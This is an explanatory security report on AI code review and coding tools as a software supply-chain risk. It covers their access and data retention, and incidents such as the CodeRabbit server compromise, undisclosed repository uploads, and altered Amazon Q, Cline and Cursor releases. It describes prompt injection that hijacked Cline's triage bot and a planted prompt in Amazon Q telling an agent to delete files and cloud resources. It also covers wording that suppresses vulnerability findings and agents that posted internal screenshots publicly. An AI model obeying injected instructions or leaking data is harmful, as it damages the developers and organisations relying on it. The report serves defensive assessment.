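# AI code analysis tools as part of the software supply chain: data theft, manipulated findings and security assessment

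## What AI code analysis tools do and what they can reach

An AI code analysis tool is software that uses a language model to read source code and report on its bugs, vulnerabilities or quality. Companies and open-source projects use these tools mainly to check proposed changes before accepting them, work that human colleagues used to do alone. A finding is a statement by the tool that the code has, or lacks, a given problem. The tool needs access to the code to produce findings, and many products also hold credentials for other systems or can change the code they read. A tool's reach is everything that someone controlling it could read, change or send using its permissions.

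A repository stores a project's source code and its history. Many projects keep theirs on GitHub, a hosting platform that Microsoft owns. To change the code, a developer works on a separate copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which submits the proposed change for review before anyone merges it into the main version. The pull request's title, description and commit messages (short notes on each saved step) are its metadata. On most public repositories, anyone with an account can open a pull request.

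Opening a pull request usually triggers the build pipeline (CI/CD), the automated jobs that test, build and release code when a repository changes. GitHub's system for this is GitHub Actions. A workflow file in the repository lists the steps, and a temporary machine called a runner carries them out. Jobs that publish software or log in to a cloud account need secrets, which are passwords, keys or access tokens that let a program use another system. An access token is a string of characters that stands in for a login and carries set permissions. When an organisation installs an app on GitHub, what the app's own token can do depends only on the permissions granted to the app, not on the rights of the person whose action triggered it, according to GitHub.

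The software supply chain is all the outside code, tools and services used to make a program, including the libraries it builds on (its dependencies) and the pipeline, together with the companies behind them. An attacker who compromises one supplier can reach many of that supplier's customers. AI code analysis tools belong to this chain, and unlike older tools, they are vulnerable to prompt injection. This is text placed in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as instructions. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the code under review as one stream of text, and nobody has found a dependable way to keep the two apart.

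### Adoption and products in late 2026

AI now writes more of the code, and AI reviewers have spread too. More than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, some 110 million, began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub statistics reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). About one pull request in seven involved an AI reviewer in late 2025, according to a figure from the company PullFlow cited in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026). GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot code review, had completed 60 million reviews by March 2026, eleven months after its launch. It accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the platform, and over 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. CodeRabbit, a startup that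 makes the most popular code review app on GitHub, said in August 2026 that it was doing more than two million reviews a week for over 17,000 customers, according to The Next Web's *CodeRabbit raised $143m to read the code AI wrote*.

These are vendors' own counts, and public data offer only a rough check on them. *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* (Tianzhou, 2026) counts the reviews that bots posted in a public archive of GitHub activity in the thirty days to 10 March 2026: 179,965 from CodeRabbit, 91,596 from Copilot, 47,694 from OpenAI's Codex and 43,520 from Google's Gemini Code Assist. Copilot's reported sixty million reviews in eleven months would average more than five million a month. Either nearly all of Copilot's reviews happen in private repositories or the two counts define a review differently, and either way the public ranking is a poor guide to the market.

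GitHub Copilot now gives one code change to several models at once, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*. In the cheapest tier, Lite, four AI reviewers vote on what to report. Balanced uses three reviewers and a fourth that checks their findings, and the new Max tier uses eight reviewers across three models. GitHub estimates that Max catches 67% of issues, Balanced 61% and Lite 57%, at median costs of $7.90, $1.18 and $0.19 a review. By that estimate, Max misses about a third of issues even with no attacker involved. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has brought its vulnerability finder Claude Security into pull requests through GitHub Actions, according to Smith (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*.

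### Four forms of deployment

Hosted services, such as CodeRabbit and its competitor Greptile, run on the vendor's computers. An owner installs the service as an app on the code platform and gives it access to either selected repositories or all of them. With CodeRabbit, "all" includes repositories the organisation creates later.

A pipeline job is a step that developers add to a workflow to run the tool on the same kind of machine as the project's tests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a ready-made step, or action, that starts their coding agent there. In *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, the cloud security company Wiz found Anthropic's claude-code-action in over 12,000 public workflows and Google's run-gemini-cli in over 1,000.

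An editor extension or command-line agent runs on the developer's machine, usually before a pull request exists. Copilot code review works in several editors, on the command line and on GitHub's website. An organisation runs a self-hosted tool on servers it controls, and may run the language model there too or send the code to an outside model.

The table shows what each form of tool can typically reach, but every entry depends on how the tool is configured. The entries for editor and command-line tools reflect that a program normally runs with the rights of the user who starts it.

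| Form | Reads | Writes | Executes | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Every repository the owner selected, in full, with pull requests and issues | Comments and review status; often code; sometimes workflow files | Analysers and model-written scripts in the vendor's sandbox | Model supplier, the web, connected systems such as issue trackers |
| Pipeline job | The repository and its history; secrets and login files present in the job | Comments at the least; in some setups files, branches and new pull requests | Anything from no commands at all to a shell on the runner | Model supplier; by default, most of the internet |
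| Editor extension or command-line agent | The open project and, unless something confines the tool, any file the developer can read, including keys | Local files, and whatever the developer's saved logins allow | Shell commands, often after the developer approves them | Model supplier, the internet, the company's internal network |
| Self-hosted tool | The repositories its operator connects | Comments at the least | Whatever its operator installs | The code platform, and either an outside model supplier or an internal model server |

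Reviewing code alone requires little of this access. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, publishes a tutorial for a home-made review bot that needs only read access to one repository, permission to read and write its pull requests, and a key for a language model. Commercial products request more because they also repair code. In August 2025, CodeRabbit's *Integrate with GitHub.com* listed write access to code, commit statuses, issues and pull requests. By November 2026, the company had added write access to checks (the pass-or-fail marks on a pull request) and to workflow files, which define the build pipeline. CodeRabbit says its agents need the workflow permission to fix failing jobs and that an installation used only for reviews never uses it. Anyone who took over the app could still use the permission, so it is part of the tool's reach.

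Pipeline actions vary just as widely. In Wiz's comparison of default settings, GitHub's ai-inference cannot write files, run commands or push code to the repository. Google's action can write files, push code and open pull requests. Anthropic's can write files and push code, but its shell can run only the version-control program git. OpenAI's can write only within its working folder and runs commands in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

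### One pull request through a hosted reviewer and a pipeline job

When a contributor opens a pull request on a repository that uses CodeRabbit, GitHub sends the company's servers a webhook, an automatic message announcing the event. According to *Our security posture* (Gill, Khanna and Loker, 2025), a queue checks the customer's subscription and usage limits, then a fresh sandbox starts for this one event, and the service copies the repository into it using a short-lived token that works only for that repository.

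CodeRabbit's *The System Behind Every Review Comment* describes a system that can run more than 50 conventional analysers on the copy and passes their results to the language model as hints. The system also collects other files, the team's guidelines, the team's reactions to earlier reviews, and web pages as context. In one of CodeRabbit's examples, the model had no information about any version of the Go programming language later than the 1.23.6 in the code, and a web search found 1.24.1. The model drafts comments, and the system tests them by generating and running small scripts in the sandbox. A filter then removes weak comments, and the rest appear on the pull request. If a developer ticks a box or asks in a comment, further agents write fixes or tests.

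Gill and colleagues published their account, which focuses on containment, weeks after outside researchers had disclosed a break-in to CodeRabbit's servers. The sandbox holds no other credentials and cannot reach the company's internal network, so they argue that an intruder would find nothing of value there. That is true for CodeRabbit's other customers, but the sandbox does contain the full source code of the customer under review and a working token for the repository. Tools in the sandbox may also connect to the internet when they need to, which gives an intruder a way to send both out.

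When the tool runs in a pipeline, the project controls more of the set-up. Alexopoulos and colleagues reprint the workflow of strapi, a popular open-source project. When someone opens a pull request or marks a draft as ready, GitHub starts a runner, which checks out the repository and launches claude-code-action. In their prompt, strapi's developers ask for a comprehensive review, including checks for vulnerabilities and of how the code handles user input and decides who may do what. The workflow also lists the tools the model may use, including commands for commenting on the pull request. The action sends the model this prompt together with the pull request's text. The model responds with a request to open a file or look through the history, and the action carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until there is a review to post as comments.

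What an outsider can reach through such a job depends heavily on the event that triggers it. If the outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the repository, the ordinary pull request trigger gives the job no access to secrets. The pull_request_target variant does give access, as do the triggers for issues and comments, even though outsiders can write the text that the model will read. By default, Anthropic's claude-code-action and OpenAI's codex-action do not run for people without write access to the repository. Wiz found that Google's action and several others leave that check to whoever writes the workflow. Other steps in the same job may leave login files for cloud services on the runner's disk, and Wiz extracted one through the wording of an issue.

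Copilot code review combines the two routes. GitHub operates the service, but the part that explores the repository runs on a GitHub Actions runner. If no runner is available, Copilot does a more limited review. Organisations can supply their own runners, which often places the tool inside their network.

### How the tools differ from a static analyser

A conventional static analyser examines code without running it and applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as a rule that user input must not reach a database query unchecked. GitHub offers one, CodeQL, alongside Copilot. A conventional analyser gives the same results for the same code, rules and settings, and the pull request description doesn't affect them. Many such tools let developers switch off a warning with a special comment, but these comments have a fixed form, so anyone can search for them.

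A language model responds to the wording of everything in its input. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured this effect on 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 repaired files, varying only what the request suggested about the code. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files when the request gave no hint, but only 3.6% when it firmly stated that the code was free of that type of vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5, the least affected of the six models, went from 95.7% to 88.8%. The starting figures overstate the models' ability to detect vulnerabilities, because GPT-4o-mini also flagged almost all the repaired files and Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that wording changes a model's answer than of how much it reduces real detection skill. Current products also run newer models than these.

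AI tools can also act on what they find. Copilot can pass its suggestions to a coding agent that opens a new pull request with the fixes. According to GitHub, Copilot's approval can also satisfy a project's required-approval rule as a colleague's would, in a preview feature that administrators must switch on. If the project requires only one approval, a mistaken approval from Copilot can then clear a change for merging without human review.

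Copilot's reviewer can also draw on outside systems through MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which let a model query sources such as an issue tracker or an internal document store. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that MCP servers customers had set up for its coding agent would automatically apply to the reviewer too, so the reviewer could gain access to a company's systems without anyone there deciding to grant it. In November, the reviewer also began using context from other repositories (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026). A customer's security assessment from that spring would therefore cover less access than the reviewer has now.

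### Who can influence the tool, and to what end

The vendor writes the tool's standing instructions, ships its updates and, in a hosted service, holds every customer's credentials. An intruder at the vendor may gain control of all of these. The model supplier, often a different company, receives the code in the prompt and provides the model that produces the findings. Customers do not always choose this supplier. Copilot code review offers no choice of model, and GitHub warns that it may use models that an organisation has not enabled in its settings. Those settings govern only the chat product.

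Contributors write the code under review and its pull request metadata. They can also edit the custom instructions that Copilot uses to review their change, because Copilot takes the project's instructions from the branch that contains the change. GitHub does this so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. Unless an administrator restricts it, people with a Copilot licence from elsewhere can also request reviews.

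An AI code analysis tool may read a dependency's code and documentation when it explores the repository or searches the web, even if the dependency's author has never heard of the project. Some of the analysers the tool runs are also third-party packages. Copilot's code review skips dependency management files such as package.json, which lists the outside libraries a JavaScript project uses, so it can review a pull request that swaps one library for another without checking the line that makes the swap.

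Any of these parties, or someone who has compromised them, can exfiltrate data or alter the findings. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of code, secrets or other data to an outsider. A suppressed finding is a real vulnerability that the tool would have reported but was led to miss or excuse. A false finding is a reported problem that does not exist, whether the tool reported it by mistake or because someone induced it to.

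An attacker can steal data through an AI code analysis tool only if the tool can reach something worth taking and has a channel to send it out. On a public repository, a review comment is enough. Wiz advises projects to assume that an attacker who controls the input will succeed with prompt injection, and to limit what the tool can then access. Limiting access works well against theft but does much less to protect the findings from manipulation, because even a tool with read-only access and no secrets has to read the contributor's text to judge the contributor's code.

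## Where source code goes in ordinary use

Unless the model runs on the customer's own servers, an AI code analysis tool sends source code to at least one other company every time someone uses it. Often several companies handle the code, because the vendor rents its models and storage from others. Each company may keep a copy under its own terms.

### From the repository to the model

The tool first selects the code it will read. Sourcery, a pull request reviewer, starts from the diff, the lines that a change adds or removes. For some changes it also includes related code, such as other places that use a changed function. According to Sourcery, it then sends the relevant parts to OpenAI and Anthropic.

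CodeRabbit works on a copy of the whole repository. It saves a prepared version of that copy, with dependencies installed, for up to seven days so that later reviews start faster. It encrypts these saved copies except for open-source projects, and customers can turn the caching off. In a 2024 copy of *Zero-data retention*, CodeRabbit promised that no traces of the code stayed on its servers after a review. A customer still relying on that promise would be wrong about what CodeRabbit stores today.

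Some tools also build an index to find relevant code without sending the whole project with every question. The code editor Cursor uploads the project in small chunks, and its server converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the server discards the text when the request ends but may keep the embeddings, file names and hashes, which are short fingerprints of the content. When a developer asks a question, the server finds the stored embeddings closest to it and returns their file locations. The editor then reads those passages from the developer's disk and uploads them again as plain text for the model.

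Willison (2025), a programmer, quotes Cursor's description of these steps and says it reminded him of research showing that embeddings can reveal almost as much as the text they encode. If that holds for code, an index needs nearly as much protection as the code does. Cursor deletes an index after six weeks of inactivity, according to a support reply in the forum thread *Has anybody had to try to cleanup after having privacy mode disabled?*.

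The prompt then goes to a model supplier, sometimes by a route the user would not expect. Cursor lets customers use their own key for a model, but their requests still pass through Cursor's servers, which assemble the final prompt. Zed, another code editor, sends such requests straight to the supplier. With models that Zed hosts, however, some requests, such as those for summaries, may go to Anthropic even if the user has selected another company's model, according to Zed's *Subprocessor List*. Subprocessors are subcontractors that handle customer data, so a list of them is a better guide than the model menu to who receives the code.

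Copies also build up on the developer's own machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores session transcripts there in plain text for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Its routine usage statistics contain no code or file paths. But a developer who uses the /feedback command to report a problem sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years.

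The findings need protecting too, since a list of unrepaired vulnerabilities may be more useful to an intruder than the code itself. Amazon says that CodeGuru Reviewer, a hosted service it does not present as a language-model tool, stores its recommendations, pull request metadata, customers' feedback and, for some connections, the access token to the customer's GitHub account. The service also keeps the source code for up to ten days after a review.

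### Retention and training terms

The data a vendor keeps depends on the product, plan and settings. The table gives the vendors' stated terms. Anthropic's and Cursor's pages are undated, so a customer who relies on them should save a copy.

| Tool and setting | What the vendor keeps | What an outside model supplier keeps | Use for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, consumer plans | Session data for 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | Anthropic is the supplier | If the user allows it |
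| Claude Code, commercial plans | Session data for 30 days; a zero-retention option exists for some customers | Anthropic is the supplier by default | Only if the customer opts in |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode on | Embeddings and file details if the user builds an index; temporary encrypted file copies | Nothing, with exceptions for suspected abuse and for some models | No |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode off | Code, prompts and editing actions, with no stated time limit | Depends on the supplier | Yes |
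| CodeRabbit | A prepared copy for up to seven days and a code index, unless the customer opts out | Nothing, according to the 2024 terms | No |
| Sourcery | No code | OpenAI up to 30 days, Anthropic nothing | No |

Cursor's Privacy Mode makes the largest difference of any setting discussed here. About half of Cursor's users had it on in 2025, according to the company. The terms for the other half let Cursor store their code and train on it.

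Zero data retention is a supplier's promise, usually with exceptions, not to store prompts and responses after it has answered. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which automatically check for misuse, according to its privacy pages. For its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models and which include Claude Fable 5, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days by default. This also applies when customers use these models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

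Anthropic introduced its data retention requirement in June 2026, arguing that it could detect sophisticated misuse only by comparing activity across many requests. Banks, law firms and healthcare providers objected that they could not use the affected models on those terms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that in September the company announced a system that would hold the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Until that system arrived, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

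A change like this affects every tool built on the model. Zed's *AI Privacy* excludes Covered Models from its zero-retention promise, and Cursor either labels models that retain data or makes an administrator enable them. Sourcery's statement that Anthropic keeps nothing can therefore be true for only some models. A buyer needs to ask which model handles the reviews, and ask again when the vendor upgrades the model.

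Customers can also change where the processing happens, within limits. If they run Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, it does not send error reports or usage statistics to Anthropic by default. Microsoft Foundry has the same defaults, but its model requests still go to Anthropic's infrastructure. Cursor runs entirely on Amazon's cloud and offers no component that customers can run on their own servers, according to its entry in Slack's app directory.

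### Excluded files and deleted secrets

Some tools let administrators list files for the tool to ignore. GitHub offers this for Copilot on its business and enterprise plans. Copilot code review skips the listed files, so it can't report problems in them.

An excluded file can still influence the prompt, because the developer's editor reads the file and may pass type information or definitions from it to Copilot. GitHub also warns that exclusions do not cover symbolic links (entries that point to a file stored elsewhere) or repositories on remote file systems. According to its documentation, exclusions are also not supported in the Edit and Agent modes of Copilot Chat. Copilot's command-line tool ignored exclusion lists until September 2026, when GitHub announced support in *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). Before then, an administrator who wrote a list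 may have wrongly believed that it protected files from the command-line tool.

Telling the model to leave a file alone is an even weaker safeguard, because the model may not control what the program around it uploads. In July 2026, the researcher cereblab showed this with Grok Build, xAI's command-line coding agent (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*). cereblab planted a file containing a unique marker in a repository, told the agent to reply "OK" without opening any files, and recorded the traffic. The program still uploaded the whole repository, through a separate channel from the one that carried the conversation. cereblab rebuilt the repository from the captured upload and found the marker intact. A second, unrelated repository gave the same result.

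The upload also included the project's Git history, which keeps earlier versions of every committed file. Anyone who receives that history can retrieve a password or other secret that someone committed and later deleted. Grok Build's bundle did not include files that nobody had ever committed (The Hacker News, 2026).

A file containing secrets can still leave the developer's machine if the agent opens it. When Grok Build read a .env file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, it sent the contents unredacted. The test used made-up values that did not resemble real keys, so it does not rule out a filter that recognises common key formats. After any such upload, the safe response is to revoke the secret and issue a new one, since deleting the file does not remove the uploaded copies.

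### Undisclosed collection and theft

All the transfers in the table are permitted, meaning that the vendor describes them and the customer accepts them. Undisclosed collection happens when a vendor's genuine product takes more than its users were told. Theft happens when someone takes code without any right to it. The thief may be a publisher whose extension is disguised spyware, or an outsider who uses prompt injection to manipulate a legitimate tool.

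Grok Build is a well-documented case of undisclosed collection. In a session on a 12-gigabyte repository whose files the model never read, the conversation used 192 kilobytes, while the storage channel had sent 5.1 gigabytes by the time cereblab stopped recording. Switching off the setting called "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads, because it controlled only training. xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*. In cereblab's comparison, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did not upload the repository in this way, so a coding agent can evidently work without doing so.

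The uploads stopped on 13 July, and Musk promised to delete everything collected. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that customers still could not tell how long xAI had held their code, whether anyone had opened it or how to confirm the deletion. Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026) cites a user's report that the tool uploaded an entire home directory, including login keys and a password database. Only one user reported this, and cereblab tested only ordinary repositories.

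Two months later a developer found similar behaviour in ZCode, a coding tool from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) describes how the program packaged a workspace with its full Git history and encrypted it so that only the server could read it. The developer was clearing disk space when he or she found a 313-megabyte encrypted snapshot and a log of 564 failed attempts to upload it. *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that Git data made up 86.6% of the snapshot. That snapshot never left the machine, but the server did accept a small one of a public repository.

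Neither of the two ZCode settings that looked relevant stopped the upload, according to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026). One controlled training, and the other controlled whether the server indexed a snapshot it had already received. The privacy policy mentioned only text, files and code that users submitted in conversation. Z.ai blamed a feature that generates documentation for a repository, which it had switched on by default, and said it destroyed the data once the documentation was ready.

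Z.ai apologised, removed the upload function and had two outside bodies check the storage. One found the storage empty, and the other found that it no longer existed. The checks support the claim that Z.ai deleted the data, but they cannot show who read or copied it beforehand. One business customer therefore asked for access logs as well as proof of deletion, according to *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Another customer said ZCode had uploaded code and server credentials from the customer's private repositories, though the extent of such uploads remained unconfirmed.

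A case that the security company Koi reported in January 2026 looks much more like theft. Koi found the same hidden code in two AI assistants for the editor Visual Studio Code, with 1.5 million installs between them. The assistants worked as advertised, and their autocomplete feature sent about 20 lines around the cursor. But whenever a developer opened or edited a file, the extensions also sent its entire contents to servers in China. The server could also trigger the collection of up to 50 files at once, and an invisible page loaded four analytics services that profiled the user.

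Koi sells software that detects such extensions, but it published how they work in enough detail for others to check. Its figure of 1.5 million developers is less reliable, since one person can install an extension several times. Koi also shows that the server could order a mass collection, but not how often it did.

Code and company data can also leak without a vendor harvesting them or an intruder stealing them. In September 2026 the security firm Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public GitHub pages. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the images included billing records. According to Ticong (2026) in *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub*, AI coding agents had put them there, using public workarounds to share screenshots. The agents had permission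 to post and chose a public place to do it.

### What a user can observe

Users can learn the most about a tool when it runs on their own machine. cereblab routed Grok Build's traffic through a proxy, a program that records what passes between the tool and the internet, and saw where each upload went, how large it was and what it contained. The size alone was a strong warning, because a short conversation should not involve uploading gigabytes of data.

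Encryption can limit what this method reveals. A proxy would have shown ZCode sending a large file to cloud storage, but the contents would have been unreadable. ferstar worked them out from records on the disk and from the program's code. Traffic from the extensions Koi reported is harder to judge because users expect an AI assistant to send code to its server. The timing was suspicious, since the extensions sent whole files when a developer had only opened them and asked nothing.

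The customer sees far less with a hosted reviewer. The code goes from GitHub to the vendor and then to the model supplier without passing through the customer's network, so the customer cannot tell a permitted transfer from an undisclosed one. The customer can check GitHub's records to see what access an app has, but only the companies that have the code can see what happens to it afterwards.

Even a careful test shows only how a tool behaved on the day of the test. xAI stopped Grok Build's uploads by changing a setting on its server, without changing the program on users' machines. A later version still contained the upload code, according to The Hacker News, so xAI could have switched the uploads back on without anyone installing an update.

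## When the vendor, the release or the model is compromised

Even if a vendor handles code as it promises, an intruder may break into its servers, publish an altered version of its product under its name, or tamper with the model that produces the findings. Customers can do little about this through their own settings, because the attack comes through a supplier they already trust.

### From one pull request to CodeRabbit's private key

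In January 2025, Amiet, a security researcher at Kudelski Security, took over one of CodeRabbit's servers using a free trial account and a pull request. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes the steps. For the test, Amiet connected a private repository of his own. He had already found two flaws in a competing reviewer, Qodo Merge.

RuboCop, one of CodeRabbit's conventional analysers, checks Ruby code. Projects adjust it with a configuration file, which can make RuboCop load an extension, and an extension is a program. CodeRabbit took the configuration file from the repository under review, so the person who opened the pull request could choose a program for RuboCop to run.

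The pull request supplied the configuration, the extension and enough ordinary Ruby code to trigger the analyser. RuboCop loaded the extension on a production server, and the extension sent the researcher the server's environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts and often include secrets. CodeRabbit normally isolated its analysers in a sandbox, but RuboCop was running outside it.

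The variables included a database password, keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. GitHub treats anyone with an app's private key as the app itself, and issues them access tokens for any account that has installed it. Each token expired within ten minutes, but the key holder could keep requesting new ones. An intruder could have copied customers' private repositories, changed their code, or replaced the files customers offered for download with malware.

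CodeRabbit's reviewer flagged the pull request as a critical security risk while the server was running the code. The attack needed no prompt injection, and a review service without AI would have had the same flaw if it had run RuboCop the same way.

The often-quoted figure of one million repositories comes from CodeRabbit's website. Amiet says it probably includes projects on other platforms, such as GitLab, which the GitHub app's key would not give access to. He counted more than 80,000 installations of the app but tried the key on only a few, to avoid disrupting the service. The way GitHub's keys work implies that this one also gave access to the rest, but he did not test that.

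A thief could do more with the same key today, because the app can now change workflow files for customers who have approved this. In January 2025, an intruder could not have rewritten a customer's build pipeline directly.

The researcher reported the flaw on 24 January. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced its keys and passwords within three hours, and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. An audit found nothing else running outside the sandbox, and automated checks now block any release that would run something outside it. The two companies published their accounts of the flaw on 19 August, almost seven months later. Customers often depend on such accounts because many flaws in hosted services never get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known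 software vulnerabilities.

CodeRabbit said in the headline of its response that nobody accessed customer data, but in the text it said only that its investigation found no evidence of access. The investigation could have missed a theft, because a thief using the key would have looked like CodeRabbit's own app, which routinely copies customers' repositories. The company did not explain how long RuboCop had been outside the sandbox, which records it had checked, or how far back they went. Its quick repair protected customers only from 24 January onwards.

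Qodo, like CodeRabbit, had a flaw that let an outsider run code on the vendor's side and reach the vendor's secrets. In an undated post, *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure*, the company confirms that the flaw was in its Git integration and that a researcher reached sensitive credentials while demonstrating it. Qodo gives far less detail, however. It does not identify the credentials or say how many customers' code they would have exposed, so an outsider cannot compare the damage in the two cases. Qodo also says that nobody exploited the flaw, but this covers only what it had found "at this stage" of the investigation.

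Qodo also fixed PR-Agent, an open-source code review tool it used to maintain, and told users they did not need to do anything. That makes sense for customers of the hosted service, but a team running its own copy of PR-Agent would presumably still have to install the fixed version.

These two companies at least responded. Other vendors never answered his reports, Amiet wrote in August 2025, and their products were still vulnerable.

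### Altered releases of Amazon Q and Cline

Users install editor extensions and command-line tools from registries and marketplaces, and programs often download new versions from there automatically. Anyone who can publish there under a vendor's name can run code on the machines of people who update, and a single publishing token may be enough to do this. The Eclipse Foundation, which operates one such registry, confirmed in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that developers had accidentally exposed a small number of these tokens in public repositories and that others could have used them to alter extensions.

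In July 2025, an attacker added a commit to the public repository of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that also reviews code. In its security bulletin, Amazon traced the access to a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the project's build configuration. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that a pull request from an account with no special access had been enough to get in. Amazon included the commit in version 1.84.0 of its Visual Studio Code extension, which had nearly a million installs.

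The attacker had added a prompt instructing the AI agent on the developer's machine to delete the user's files, and then to use logins found on the machine to delete the resources in the user's Amazon cloud account. The attack could therefore affect much more than source code. Conventional malware scanners also had little to detect, because the destructive part was a set of instructions in English.

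Amazon found that a syntax error had kept the code from running and reported no harm to customers. The attacker claimed to have broken the code on purpose, as a protest against the company's security. The altered version was available for about a week before outside researchers warned about it. Amazon then found the commit, revoked the credentials and released a clean version.

In February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of the command-line tool for Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the only change in this release, version 2.3.0, was an installation script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours on 17 February. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

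*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. Its title counts every download as a compromised machine, although some were probably repeat installations or automated jobs. In The Hacker News, Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. But the attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole every secret on the machine.

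The theft of the token is more specific to AI tools, because the attacker got in through one that had no part in building or publishing Cline. Cline used a bot based on Anthropic's Claude to sort new GitHub issues. The attacker took control of the bot through prompt injection, then planted files in the pipeline's cache, which stores material for later jobs to reuse. Those files gave the attacker a way into the jobs that built and published Cline, and access to the publishing credentials, according to the AI Incident Database.

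Cline also had time to prevent the attack. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, and somebody found his test and copied it before he published anything. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates his publication to 9 February, eight days before the altered release. Both accounts can be true if the attacker stole the token before Khan published and used it afterwards. The token still worked on 17 February, the day of the altered release.

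A careful user could have noticed something wrong with the package. Plate advised users to watch for releases that suddenly lack an attestation, a signed record of how and where a package was built. A thief with only the publishing token can upload a package but cannot easily produce that record.

### A verified publisher in Cursor's marketplace

For about eleven hours on 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. At most 5,000 users were affected, according to Cursor's *Security notice* of the same day. The copy carried Anthropic's name, and Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user turns this off, so many of those affected may have received it without taking any action.

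The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It sent the attacker the computer and user names, the user's Git email address and public IP address, and the names, but not the values, of environment variables. It then tried to give the attacker remote login access by adding the attacker's key to the machine and opening a connection to an outside server. This failed on most machines because enabling remote login requires administrator rights.

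The extension could have taken much more, since it ran with the editor's permissions and could very likely read source code and other local files. Cursor therefore told affected users to replace any credentials on the machine. It also warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough, because the code left behind separate scripts that retried the connection about once a minute.

Cursor found the copy on the day it appeared, but its first notice was incomplete. It named one version, 2.1.313, and listed the fingerprints of two files, one for macOS and one for Windows. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese version of the notice as updated on 30 October, lists four files across two versions. Only one of the four matches a fingerprint in the first notice, so a company that searched its machines on the first day for those fingerprints alone would have missed the other three. The updated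 notice also gives no number of users.

As of 2 November, neither Anthropic nor Cursor had disclosed how the attacker published under Anthropic's name. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the copy came from Anthropic's verified account on the marketplace. A member of Anthropic's staff responded that the company had neither built nor published it, that nobody had compromised Anthropic's systems, and that someone had abused access to Cursor's marketplace. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace, which would be a sensible response to a break-in there but does not prove one happened.

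A customer could have assessed Anthropic thoroughly and still received this copy, because the official extension was clean and the danger came from a store run by a different company. Anyone assessing a tool therefore also needs to know where its updates come from.

### Plugin4Shell and the limits of pinning

A common defence against altered releases is pinning, which means recording the exact version that somebody has reviewed and installing only that one. Git gives each saved version its own hash, which a marketplace can record. If a plug-in's owner later adds malicious code, the new version will have a different hash, so the pin should keep it out.

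Pinning matters for plug-ins, the add-ons that give a coding agent new functions, because they run with all the user's permissions. Red Hat (2026) warns that without a pin, anyone who reinstalls a plug-in gets whatever its repository contains at that moment. One malicious commit then reaches everyone who installs the plug-in afterwards.

In September 2026 the security company AIR announced that plug-in version pins had not worked properly in four leading agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that each agent requested the pinned version from Git but never checked that it had received that version. Someone who controlled the plug-in's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git looks up versions to supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

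Claude Code and Codex also updated plug-ins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless plug-in with a malicious version without the user doing anything. The new code could then have accessed anything the developer could, including source code and company systems.

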